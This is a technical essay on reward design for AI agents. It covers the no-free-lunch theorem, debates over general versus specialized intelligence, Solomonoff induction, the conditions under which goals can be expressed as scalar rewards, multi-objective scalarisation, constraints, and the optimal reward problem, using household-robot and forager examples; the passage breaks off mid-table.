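The no-free-lunch theorem compares methods of learning and search, and it is not an argument against having a single objective. In the drawer example, the arrangement varied, but the objective was always one point for a correct prediction. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a theorem prover and a kitchen robot need different rewards. The two-task argument about the lamp supports that claim instead.

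The result also depends on equal weights. Suppose that in real kitchens the third drawer matches the second in 80% of homes. Then predicting "the same as the last drawer" is right 80% of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 20% of the time. Equal weighting is a strong assumption because it makes what the robot has seen useless as evidence about what it hasn't seen. Real robots don't have to work in the average of all possible kitchens, but equal weighting would count kitchens where dropped glasses bounce as heavily as kitchens where they break.

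Mathematics is even less like the average problem. Fixed rules determine whether Lean accepts a string of symbols as a proof. A search method for proofs only has to do well on the labelling of strings as "valid" or "invalid" that those rules produce, not on every conceivable labelling.

Legg and Hutter answered critics who thought the no-free-lunch theorem made universal intelligence impossible. They argued that the theorem assumes a uniform average over tasks, whereas their measure weights tasks unequally. This is correct, but it makes the measure depend entirely on the weights, and Leike and Hutter showed that almost any agent can be ranked highest with the right choice of weights.

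### Finite energy, proteins and laundry

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv make a different case against generality, based on cost. LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, present their argument as another way of putting the no-free-lunch theorem. Written out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

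1. Any system has a finite amount of energy to spend on learning.
2. A truly general system has to learn every computable task, and there are infinitely many.
3. How well a system does a task depends on the energy it directs at that task.
4. When finite energy is spread over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero.
5. A system that directs its energy at a finite set of tasks will therefore do better on those tasks.

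They conclude that a definition of AGI covering anything computable, such as Legg and Hutter's, sets a goal that nobody can reach.

The no-free-lunch theorem also holds for learners with unlimited energy, so this is not really the same point. The counting in the drawer example didn't depend on how long the robot could think. Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if a new kind of computer made today's limits irrelevant, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Supporters of *bounded optimality*, which judges an agent by the best that its own hardware allows, would disagree.

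A system with finite energy can give some to each of infinitely many tasks if it divides the energy unequally, with half going to the first task, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. An equal split would leave nothing for each task. But under any split, only finitely many tasks can get more than a given positive amount, so if every task needs at least some fixed minimum, the system cannot supply them all.

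The assumption most open to challenge is that performance on a task depends only on the energy directed at that task. Goldfeder and colleagues don't state it separately, but their conclusion needs it. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 100 units of energy for ten household tasks. If nothing learned on one task helps with another, an equal split gives each task 10 units. But if all ten require the robot to recognise and grip objects, the developer might spend 60 units on those shared skills and 4 on the skills specific to each task, so that every task would benefit from 64 units. Adding more tasks of the same kind would reduce the 4 units but not the 60.

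Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on many tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They add that it can do harm when the tasks compete for room in the network or pull its parameters in opposite directions. Researchers call this harm *negative transfer*. Developers have to measure which effect is larger for a particular mix of tasks.

For the collection of *all* tasks, however, the no-free-lunch theorem supports the disputed step. If every possible sequence of problems is weighted equally, solving one problem gives, on average, no help with the next. The finite-energy argument is therefore strongest against a system that must master every computable task, and much weaker against one that has to cook, clean and shop in a world where the same objects recur.

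The argument from averaging over all tasks is even weaker support for the paper's claim that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, because an equal split between only two tasks would leave each with half the energy. For this claim, the paper relies on other evidence. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, made its great advance with a design and training specific to that problem. Biologists find that organisms suited to many habitats seldom have the ideal traits for any one of them. Planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, but a specialist can often avoid that case by restricting what it has to deal with.

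A protein specialist should do at least as well on proteins as a system trained on both proteins and laundry with the same budget, because its developers could copy the other system's training, including the laundry tasks, if that helped. But this comparison gives the specialist the whole budget. A developer who needs all ten household tasks done and has 100 units in total can give each of ten specialists only 10 units, and in the example above they would do worse than the single system with its 60 shared units.

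Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different queries to different parts of the network. So one network could fold both proteins and laundry if it had a separate part for each. The remaining dispute is about how engineers should arrange the inside of a system, and settling it would not determine whether the system's parts should share a reward.

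In place of AGI, they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They specify useful tasks to rule out a possibly infinite set of worthless ones, but do not define "useful". Anyone comparing two such systems would have to define it, and would again be choosing weights for tasks.

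### Hassabis's objection

The dispute had already become public before the paper appeared. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. As Goldfeder and colleagues report the objection, a universal system acts well in every computable environment, whereas a general one can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Hassabis holds that the human brain is general in this sense, as a Turing machine is. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.)

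Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they are not confusing the two, because humans are neither. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but even if they were, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, yet a program on an ordinary modern computer plays far better. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

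Hassabis's distinction escapes the finite-energy argument because a system that can learn any task does not have to learn every task. It can spend its energy only on the tasks that come up. The adaptable system that Goldfeder and colleagues want would work similarly, so part of the disagreement is about the word "general". Their answer is stronger against the phrase "enough time, memory and data". A robot that needed a thousand years of practice to learn to load a dishwasher would be general by Hassabis's standard but useless to a household. The Carlsen example is less persuasive, because losing to a chess program shows only that he is not the best possible player, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense does not require him to be.

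### Solomonoff induction as a reply

If no method can beat the others without favouring some worlds in advance, a learner needs a defensible way to choose which worlds to favour. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts by combining the forecasts of all possible programs and giving more weight to the shorter ones.

The mathematics of combining forecasts is simple. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be the probability that forecaster $i$ gives to the data $x$ that actually turn up, and let $w_i$ be its weight. The combined forecast is $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i \nu_i(x)$. None of the terms is negative, so $\xi(x)$ is at least as large as $w_i \nu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

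$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu_i(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The two terms on the left are each forecaster's *log loss*, a penalty in bits that is larger the less probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Predicting a coin toss at 50% gives a loss of one bit. If a forecaster has a weight of 1/1,024, the combination's total loss can never exceed that forecaster's by more than 10 bits, however much data there is.

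The weights still depend on the programming language, so Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute standard of simplicity. They count a program as simple if it is short for a learner who can look up everything already available to it, including installed software, stored data and the web. They call these resources the learner's *information vantage point*. On a computer with an internet connection, for example, a short command can download the text of *Hamlet*, but no short command can produce next year's sports results. If the learner has access to a better programming language, that language is also part of its vantage point.

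Their main theorem limits how far any rival can get ahead:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + c.$$

$M^q$ is the Solomonoff predictor with access to the stored information $q$, $\mu_p$ is a rival whose code is $p$, and $L$ is the log loss on the data $x$. $MI^q(p : x)$ is the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is in $q$. It is the number of bits by which a description of the data gets shorter when the code is available in addition to $q$. The constant $c$ depends only on the reference computer.

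Suppose the lamp stays on only when a guest is due, and the guest comes on about half of all nights with no pattern. A rival predictor whose code contains the guest's travel dates could be ahead by about 100 bits after 100 nights. If the Solomonoff predictor also has the dates, that lead disappears, apart from the constant. A further theorem shows that a short program cannot reliably generate such information, even with random guessing. These results guarantee that no realistic alternative will do much better than $M^q$, but not that $M^q$ will predict well.

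*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* notes that it is easy to find a predictor that beats the universal mixture in one chosen environment, though it will probably do worse in others. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that such a specialist has information about its environment built in, while classical Solomonoff induction starts without it and can lag behind by a "constant" that is very large in practice. Moving that information into $q$ removes the disadvantage, but an engineer has to decide what goes into $q$.

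The more serious limit is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence where it always gives the correct next bit the lower probability, while another predictor, about as fast, confidently gets every bit right. The gap between them can grow without limit. So the guarantee does not carry over to real systems, although some show signs of a similar bias toward simplicity. In large feedforward networks, for instance, more of the possible parameter settings produce functions that a much smaller network could also compute. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this bias extends to all short programs.

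The theorem is also about prediction, which is safer than acting. A predictor with badly chosen weights sees the correct answer after each guess, so its mistakes add up to a limited number of bits. Leike and Hutter found no such protection for AIXI, which learns only about the actions it takes. If its initial weights make disaster nearly certain when it opens a cupboard, it leaves the cupboard shut and never discovers that it holds only plates. More exploration would correct the error, but the exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

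## Combining several aims in one number

The reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed by some reward. It allows each task to have its own reward, so neither the lamp example nor the no-free-lunch theorem refutes it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes this assumption as central to current reinforcement learning theory. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. A household wants its robot to be quick, quiet and careful, and if the hypothesis is true, one number can combine all three aims.

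### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that a single reward can also produce abilities such as perception, memory and language, without a separate reward for each. They imagine a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness, perhaps as judged by occasional human inspection. To earn more reward, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, predict mess from what people say and encourage small children to make less of it. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It worked out openings and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. This is weak evidence about the kitchen robot, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at Go but people may disagree about what counts as clean.

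Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much for intelligence, since a robot rewarded for its user's healthy eating would need much the same perception and dexterity. Even if they are right, two equally able robots could treat the half-finished jigsaw differently, so the designer still needs a reward that produces the behaviour she wants. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that human feedback can supply a reward for goals that seem too fuzzy to write down.

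### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues identified five conditions that a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories, such as a 90% chance of a tidy kitchen and a 10% chance of a broken plate. A goal can be expressed by a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, with a discount rate that may also depend on them, if and only if it meets all five conditions. The first four, all of which an ordinary household's preferences could violate, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

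*Completeness* means that, for any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or considers them equally good. A resident may be unable to choose between a fast robot that sometimes chips a plate and a slow one that never does. This need not mean she considers them equally good. If she did, she would choose the fast robot once it became a minute faster, but she may still be unable to decide. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that "I can't compare them" is a rational answer that shows where aims conflict. Methods that learn rewards from human comparisons commonly discard such answers. Drago and colleagues keep them and fit a reward with several components, in which one option clearly beats another only if it is better on all of them. This makes the reward harder to fit, and somebody still has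 to choose from the set of defensible behaviours that results.

*Transitivity* requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Suppose three family members rank a fast, a quiet and a thorough clean. The first prefers fast, then quiet, then thorough. The second prefers quiet, then thorough, then fast, and the third prefers thorough, then fast, then quiet. By two votes to one, the family prefers fast to quiet, quiet to thorough, and thorough to fast. No reward can reproduce these majority preferences because they are not transitive, even though each person's are.

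*Independence* means that if one plan is better than another, it stays better when the same coin decides whether to replace each with the same third plan. Limits on an average can violate independence, as a constrained problem in Bowling and colleagues' paper shows. Suppose a loud kitchen clean scores 1 for speed and −1 for peace, and a quiet one scores 0 and 1. The family wants as much speed as possible, provided that peace averages at least zero. Loud cleaning every night breaks the limit, so the family prefers a nightly coin toss between loud and quiet. Now replace half the nights in each plan with quiet cleans. The first plan is then loud on half of all nights and just meets the limit, while the coin-toss plan is loud on only a quarter, so the family now prefers the first plan.

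*Continuity* means there is always a break-even point. Suppose a spotless floor is better than a clean one, and either is better than a scalded child. Then at some probability of a scald, the gamble on a spotless floor is exactly as good as a certain clean floor. A parent who says no probability of a scald is small enough to accept violates this condition. Hardly anyone lives by the parent's rule, since people boil pasta with children in the room, but a designer might well want a robot to follow it.

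The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. It makes the value of a history split neatly into its first event and the rest:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t$ is the first event, $h$ is everything after it, $u$ is the value of a history, $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The first event can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse which one is better. Feeding a cat breaks this condition, because filling the bowl is better than leaving it empty if nobody has fed the cat, but worse if the robot filled it ten minutes ago.

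Bowling and colleagues argue that a person can state a consistent goal and still pursue it badly. This answers the objection that people are too inconsistent for any of this to apply to them when the case is one inconsistent person, but not when it is the family of three, whose members are all consistent.

### Going round the same way

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action. Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that no such reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction", given to a robot on a grid, where the state is just the robot's position. The robot may go north, south, east or west, but it may not change direction.

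A smaller version has a short proof. A robot circles a kitchen island, stopping at the sink and at the stove. From either stop it can set off clockwise or anticlockwise, and both routes lead to the other stop. The owner doesn't mind which way it goes as long as it keeps going the same way round. Let a clockwise move earn $a$ at the sink and $b$ at the stove, and an anticlockwise move $c$ at the sink and $d$ at the stove. Over two moves, the possible policies earn:

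| Policy | Reward over two moves | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | $a + b$ | Yes |
| Always anticlockwise | $c + d$ | Yes |
| Clockwise from the sink, anticlockwise from the stove | $a + d$ | No |
| Anticlockwise from the sink, clockwise from the stove | $c + b$ | No |

The two acceptable policies earn $a+b+c+d$ between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger total, which is impossible. Discounting the second move only multiplies $b$ and $d$ by the same factor, so the proof still works.

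The designer could reward clockwise moves, and the robot would then keep going the same way round. But she can't both rule out reversing and let the robot choose the direction. So the practical loss is smaller than "no reward can express this task" suggests, though that choice would be useful if one direction later proved harder for the robot.

To see how common it is for no reward to express a task, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so those shares are weak evidence of how often real tasks lack a reward. The researchers' efficient algorithms are more useful to designers. Given a task in a finite environment,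 they either produce a reward for it or establish that none exists.

### Adding memory to the state

The island problem disappears if the state also records which way the robot last moved. The designer gives one point for repeating the last direction and nothing for reversing, so going round the island in either direction earns the full reward. Recording whether the cat has had its dinner solves the other problem.

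With enough memory, the fifth condition becomes unnecessary. The first four guarantee a value $u$ for every history, and the designer can pay for each event according to how much it changes that value:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

In this formula, $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $t$ is the new event. If the value of an evening goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to the final value of 5. The total always equals the final value, so it ranks histories exactly as the designer does. But with ten possible events at each step, there are a trillion histories of twelve steps. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is a reasonable target for learning.

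Often the robot needs to remember only one more number. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean will prefer the steady total, but the agent can produce it only if its state includes the first reward.

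### The objection that one number is not enough

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues that an agent should receive a list of rewards, one for each aim. It points out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises, and that no single number can represent some strict orders of priority. It adds that an agent trained on one fixed mixture of aims learns only about that mixture. If a baby arrives and quiet starts to matter more, a robot trained this way has to learn again, whereas one that kept a separate total for each aim could switch almost at once. Successor features allow this quick switch when the new reward is still a weighted sum of the same features.

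The reply is that any fixed trade-off can be written as one number. Suppose the designer has a rule $f$, however complicated, that turns an evening's totals for speed and care into a score. The robot keeps both running totals in its state, gets no reward until the evening is over, and then receives $f(\text{speed}, \text{care})$.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley themselves describe this construction for a rule that maximises one aim once another has reached a threshold. They object that a reward that arrives only at the end makes learning slow, and that a robot that already stores separate totals might as well learn from them directly. They also recall that Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after a talk they gave in 2015.

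Sutton's side has the stronger argument about what a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues accept that lists of rewards can express goals that no single reward can, but point out that every such goal breaks at least one of their conditions. Anyone who finds the conditions compelling will regard those goals as mistakes. The design that Vamplew and colleagues favour also converts the list into a number when the agent chooses what to do. Their case is much stronger when the designer doesn't yet know the trade-off or expects it to change. Keeping a separate total for each aim also lets a robot explain that it went left because this halved the risk of hitting somebody, though it took a few seconds longer. Separate totals require more computation, and the amount grows with the number of aims.

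### How weights select behaviour

Suppose a robot can clear the table in three ways, each scored from 0 to 10 for speed and for care. Policy A sweeps everything into the dishwasher and scores (10, 0). Policy B works steadily and scores (4, 4). Policy C wraps each glass in a cloth and scores (0, 10). A weighted sum gives speed a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and care the rest:

$$S = w \times \text{speed} + (1 - w) \times \text{care}.$$

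A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$, and B scores 4 for any $w$. A scores at least 5 if $w$ is at least 0.5, and C scores more than 5 if $w$ is less than 0.5. So B never has the highest weighted sum, even if it is the only one of the three the owner would tolerate.

Yet neither A nor C matches B on both aims. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, and their scores form the *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs that no available policy improves on. On a graph of speed against care, B lies below the straight line from A to C, where the front bends inwards. Vamplew and colleagues note that no linear weighting will favour a point in such a region. If B scored (6, 6), it would lie beyond the line, and the weighted sum would favour it for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

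The robot's behaviour therefore need not change smoothly with the weight. Lowering $w$ from 0.99 to 0.51 changes nothing, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the robot from its most careless policy to its slowest. Ranking the policies by the worse of their two scores instead selects B, whose worse score is 4, compared with 0 for A and C.

### Scoring each run or the average

B loses its advantage if the robot can choose between A and C by tossing a coin each evening. Over many evenings, the scores average (5, 5), which beats B on both aims. On any single evening, though, the robot is either careless or slow.

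| Policy | Average speed | Average care | Equal-weight sum | Worse score, averaged over runs | Worse of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last two columns apply the same rule, one before averaging over runs and the other after. Let $v$ be the pair of scores from one run, $f$ the rule and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over runs. The *expected scalarised return*, $\mathbb{E}[f(v)]$, applies the rule to each run and then averages the results, while the *scalarised expected return*, $f(\mathbb{E}[v])$, averages the scores first and then applies the rule. The two are equal for a weighted sum. Under the worse-score rule, the coin toss has an expected scalarised return of 0 and a scalarised expected return of 5.

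A designer should score the average when good results make up for bad ones. This works for electricity use, because heavy and light use even out on the monthly bill. It does not work for dropped heirlooms or false proofs, because a success elsewhere does not undo the failure. A sound proof of one theorem, for example, does not repair a false proof of another.

An agent trained on a single reward can aim only at the version that scores each run. The worse-of-averages rule violates the independence condition, which requires that swapping equally good options inside a gamble make no difference. Under this rule, A and C are equally good, but a coin toss between C and C scores 0, while one between A and C scores 5. No reward can reproduce that ranking, however much the robot remembers.

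A weighted sum still can't select a compromise when coin tosses are allowed. At equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, so training on that sum won't favor a fair coin toss between A and C over choosing A every night, even if the designer wants the coin toss.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

The worse-score rule is a simple case of *Chebyshev scalarisation*, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. The designer notes the best score available on each aim, measures how far a policy falls short on each, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

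$$\min_{\pi} \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - v_i^{\pi}).$$

Here $z_i$ is the best score on aim $i$, $v_i^{\pi}$ is the score of policy $\pi$ and $w_i$ is the weight. In the table-clearing example, the best score on each aim is 10. With weights of 0.5 each, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and C and 3 for B, so B wins. B still wins if the weight on speed is anywhere between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, A or C wins, so the designer can reach all three policies by changing the weights.

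This rule suits tasks in which no aim should be sacrificed for the others, such as keeping three residents reasonably content. It can work badly if the designer measures shortfalls from an ideal that no policy can reach, instead of from the best available score. If the ideal is silence and the robot's motor is always loud, noise may remain the largest shortfall whatever the robot does, so becoming quicker or more careful would not improve its score. Smoothed versions of the rule reduce this problem by giving the smaller shortfalls a little weight.

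*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smoothed version in a simulated city that divides resources such as water, food and labour among competing demands. Some of its 19 problems have Pareto fronts that bend inwards. The policy also took the weights as an input, so a user could ask for a different trade-off without retraining it, whereas a fixed scalarisation ties a policy to one set of weights.

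### Priorities and thresholds

A *lexicographic* order ranks aims by priority, so a lower aim matters only when the higher ones tie. It suits a theorem prover whose proofs should be correct first and short second. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so ties are common and length often decides. With a finely graded care score, though, two policies would almost never tie, so speed would rarely matter.

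Designers can avoid this by setting a threshold. If the robot must score at least 3 for care on every run and should otherwise be as fast as possible, it will choose B. Raising the threshold to 5 leaves only C.

If scores come in whole points, a weighted sum can imitate a strict priority. Suppose a checklist has five primary items worth 5 points each and four secondary items worth 1 point each. Missing one primary item lowers the score by more than all four secondary items can add. But the two methods can differ when there is risk. A 10% chance of missing a primary item loses only 0.5 points on average, so maximizing the weighted sum would mean taking that risk to gain one secondary item, while a strict priority would rule it out. A parent who refuses any risk of a scald is applying a strict priority.

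In *EvoIdeator* (2026), researchers at Huawei and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam used such a checklist to train a small language model to write research proposals. Another model judged each proposal on five primary items (grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risk, and method) and four secondary ones (writing, innovation, length, and layout). A proposal that passed at least four primary items received one point for each primary item it passed. Any other proposal received one point for every item it passed, primary or secondary.

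The published formula for this reward is not lexicographic, although the researchers call it that. A proposal that passes three primary items and all four secondary items earns 7 points, while one that passes all nine items earns 5. If the first proposal also passed a fourth primary item, its reward would fall from 7 to 4.

After a round of revision, the trained model still did better than the untrained one on every primary item. Its pass rate rose from 19% to 35% on risk and from 39% to 58% on method, but fell from 33% to 18% on length. The researchers attribute weak results on length and innovation to the priority they gave scientific rigour. That explanation is doubtful because the model's first drafts passed only about 1.5 of the five primary items on average when a separate model judged them, and at that level the formula counts all nine items equally.

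### Constraints and their multipliers

Designers often know a limit without knowing an exchange rate. It is easier to say "spend at most $2,000 on computation" than to say how many dollars a proof is worth. A *constrained* formulation maximises one aim while keeping the others within limits, and a common way to solve it uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. Suppose the robot should be as fast as possible while care averages at least 3. The algorithm trains on

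$$\text{speed} + \lambda\,(\text{care} - 3),$$

raising the multiplier $\lambda$ (lambda) when care is below 3 and lowering it when care is above 3.

At $\lambda = 0$ only speed counts, so the robot uses A and care is 0. If the algorithm adds a tenth of the deficit to $\lambda$ after each round, $\lambda$ rises by 0.3 a round and reaches 1.2 after four rounds. C then scores 8.4 and A scores 6.4, so the robot switches to C. Care jumps to 10, well above the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.7 to 0.5 and the robot returns to A. In the long run, the robot spends seven rounds on A for every three on C. Speed averages 7 and care averages 3, which is the best any mixture of the three policies can do under this limit.

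The algorithm found that the limit corresponds to a weight of about 1, so the designer never had to specify one. But if she stops training at an arbitrary round, the robot she gets will be either A or C. At $\lambda = 1$, the two score the same, so a reward fixed at that value would not determine how often the robot should use each. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2020 result by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári that scalarisation cannot, in general, turn constrained problems into ordinary ones with a single reward.

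Limits on an average work well for budgets, electricity and noise over a month. If care has to reach 3 every evening, the right answer is B, but no value of $\lambda$ makes the formula choose B, because it is still a weighted sum. The designer would then have to build the limit into the score for each run or prevent the robot from taking actions that break the limit.

### Changing the units

The effect of a weight depends on the units in which its aim is measured. Suppose a fast robot clears the kitchen in 20 minutes and breaks something one evening in ten, while a careful one takes 25 minutes and breaks nothing. The reward subtracts 1 point for each unit of time and 20 points for each breakage. With time in minutes, the fast robot averages −22 and the careful one −25, so training favours the fast one. With time in hours, the scores are about −2.33 and −0.42, so training favours the careful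 one. The weights are still 1 and 20, but the reward now subtracts one point per hour instead of one per minute, so the effective weight on time is a sixtieth of what it was. To keep the original behaviour, the designer would have to subtract 60 points per hour. Multiplying the whole reward by 60 would not change which robot training favours, because the ratio between the two weights would stay the same.

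Chebyshev weights depend on units in the same way. Changing units does not affect a strict priority order, and a limit allows the same policies if it is converted to the new unit, as when 30 minutes is written as half an hour.

Designers sometimes try to remove units by dividing each aim by its range across the candidate policies. The effective weights then depend on which policies are on the list. If two policies take 20 and 25 minutes, the range is 5 minutes. Adding a two-hour policy that nobody would choose raises the range to 100 minutes and cuts the effective weight on time to a twentieth of what it was. This can change the choice between the two original policies.

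## How limits on perception, time and computation change the best reward

Real systems often fail to learn the available policy that earns the most reward, because they cannot see enough, learn fast enough or plan far enough ahead. The previous section did not account for these limits. When an agent is bounded in this way, the designer's own objective can be a poor training reward.

### The best program for a given machine

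A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. But working out that action takes time, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would eventually find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time.

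They proposed choosing the best program instead of the best action:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E).$$

$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, $E$ is the range of environments it may face, and $V$ is the average value to the designer of what happens when the machine runs program $l$. A program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ that maximizes $V$ is *bounded-optimal*. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. Only some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected results under tournament rules. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, although Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which program that was for chess. They proved their results for simpler cases, such as a machine that has to route each letter to a bin before the next one arrives.

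Under this definition, only a program's results matter. As Russell and Subramanian point out, the program need not represent the designer's objective. The best program for a limited machine might therefore pursue a different objective.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made the training reward itself the thing to optimise. The designer takes the agent as given, including its sensors and its way of learning, and asks which reward would lead that agent to do best on the designer's objective. This is the *optimal reward problem*:

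$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, U(h) \;\middle|\; h \sim \langle G(R), E \rangle \right].$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $G(R)$ is the agent pursuing reward $R$, $h$ is the history that agent produces in environment $E$, and $U$ is the designer's score for the history. $R$ affects the score only by changing what the agent does. Singh and colleagues call $U$ "fitness" because they were also interested in why evolution made animals enjoy play and exploration as well as food.

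If the candidate reward functions include the designer's own objective, the best candidate does at least as well as that objective by definition. Sorg (2011) argues in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that the best candidate can do no better when the agent has no limits, because such an agent already behaves optimally when rewarded with the designer's objective. Any gain from a different reward must therefore come from making up for a limit. The experiments examined several limits separately.

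### A forager that cannot see its food

Singh and colleagues simulated a bird in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird knows where it is but cannot see the worm until it reaches the worm's square. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

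The bird learns a model of its world by counting what has followed each action in each situation, and then follows the plan with the highest predicted reward. Its model uses only the current observation, so it cannot represent the fact that the bird has just checked a corridor and found nothing. The candidate rewards had two parts:

$$R = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

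Here $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0 when $c$ is 1, 0.5 when $c$ is 2, and 0.99 when $c$ is 100. The weights are $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$.

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 61. A bird whose reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions not tried recently ate 409.

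The reward for eating worked so badly because the model kept predicting food wherever the bird had found it before, and the bird got stuck acting on those predictions. The recency term needed a large weight to overcome them, even though the designer did not care about novelty. Some weight on eating was still necessary, or the bird would have eaten only by accident. A household robot looking for a mug could get stuck in a similar way, by repeatedly returning to the cupboard where it found the last one.

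The better reward did not fully make up for the missing information. Sorg and colleagues ran the same experiment for 200,000 steps, and the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step with the same weights. A more demanding agent, which tracked the corridors it had checked and used this in its plans, ate 0.1153, so the bird with the changed reward ate about 65% of what was possible. The comparison with the eating-only reward is also slightly uneven, because the recency term depends on a record of past actions and so adds memory that the bird's planner lacks. A designer who can store that record might do better to give the planner a memory of which corridors the bird has visited since the last worm.

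### Places the agent models badly

In two more experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a model that was wrong in one part of the grid. In the Dark Room world, the shortest route to the food runs through two dark squares that the bird cannot tell apart. Rewarded only for eating, the bird kept entering the room and leaving on the side it had entered from, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. In the Windy world, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, but the bird's model assumes that its movements do not depend on where the worm is. The bird kept trying to push past the fan when going round would have been quicker.

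Each candidate reward combined a term for eating, a term for the model's recent error and a bonus for unfamiliar actions, with the bonus fading as the agent practised them. In both worlds, the best weights were positive for eating, strongly negative for model error and slightly positive for unfamiliar actions. The researchers rounded these weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 and used the same values in both worlds.

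| Training reward | Worms per 1,000 steps, Dark Room | Worms per 1,000 steps, Windy |
|---|---|---|
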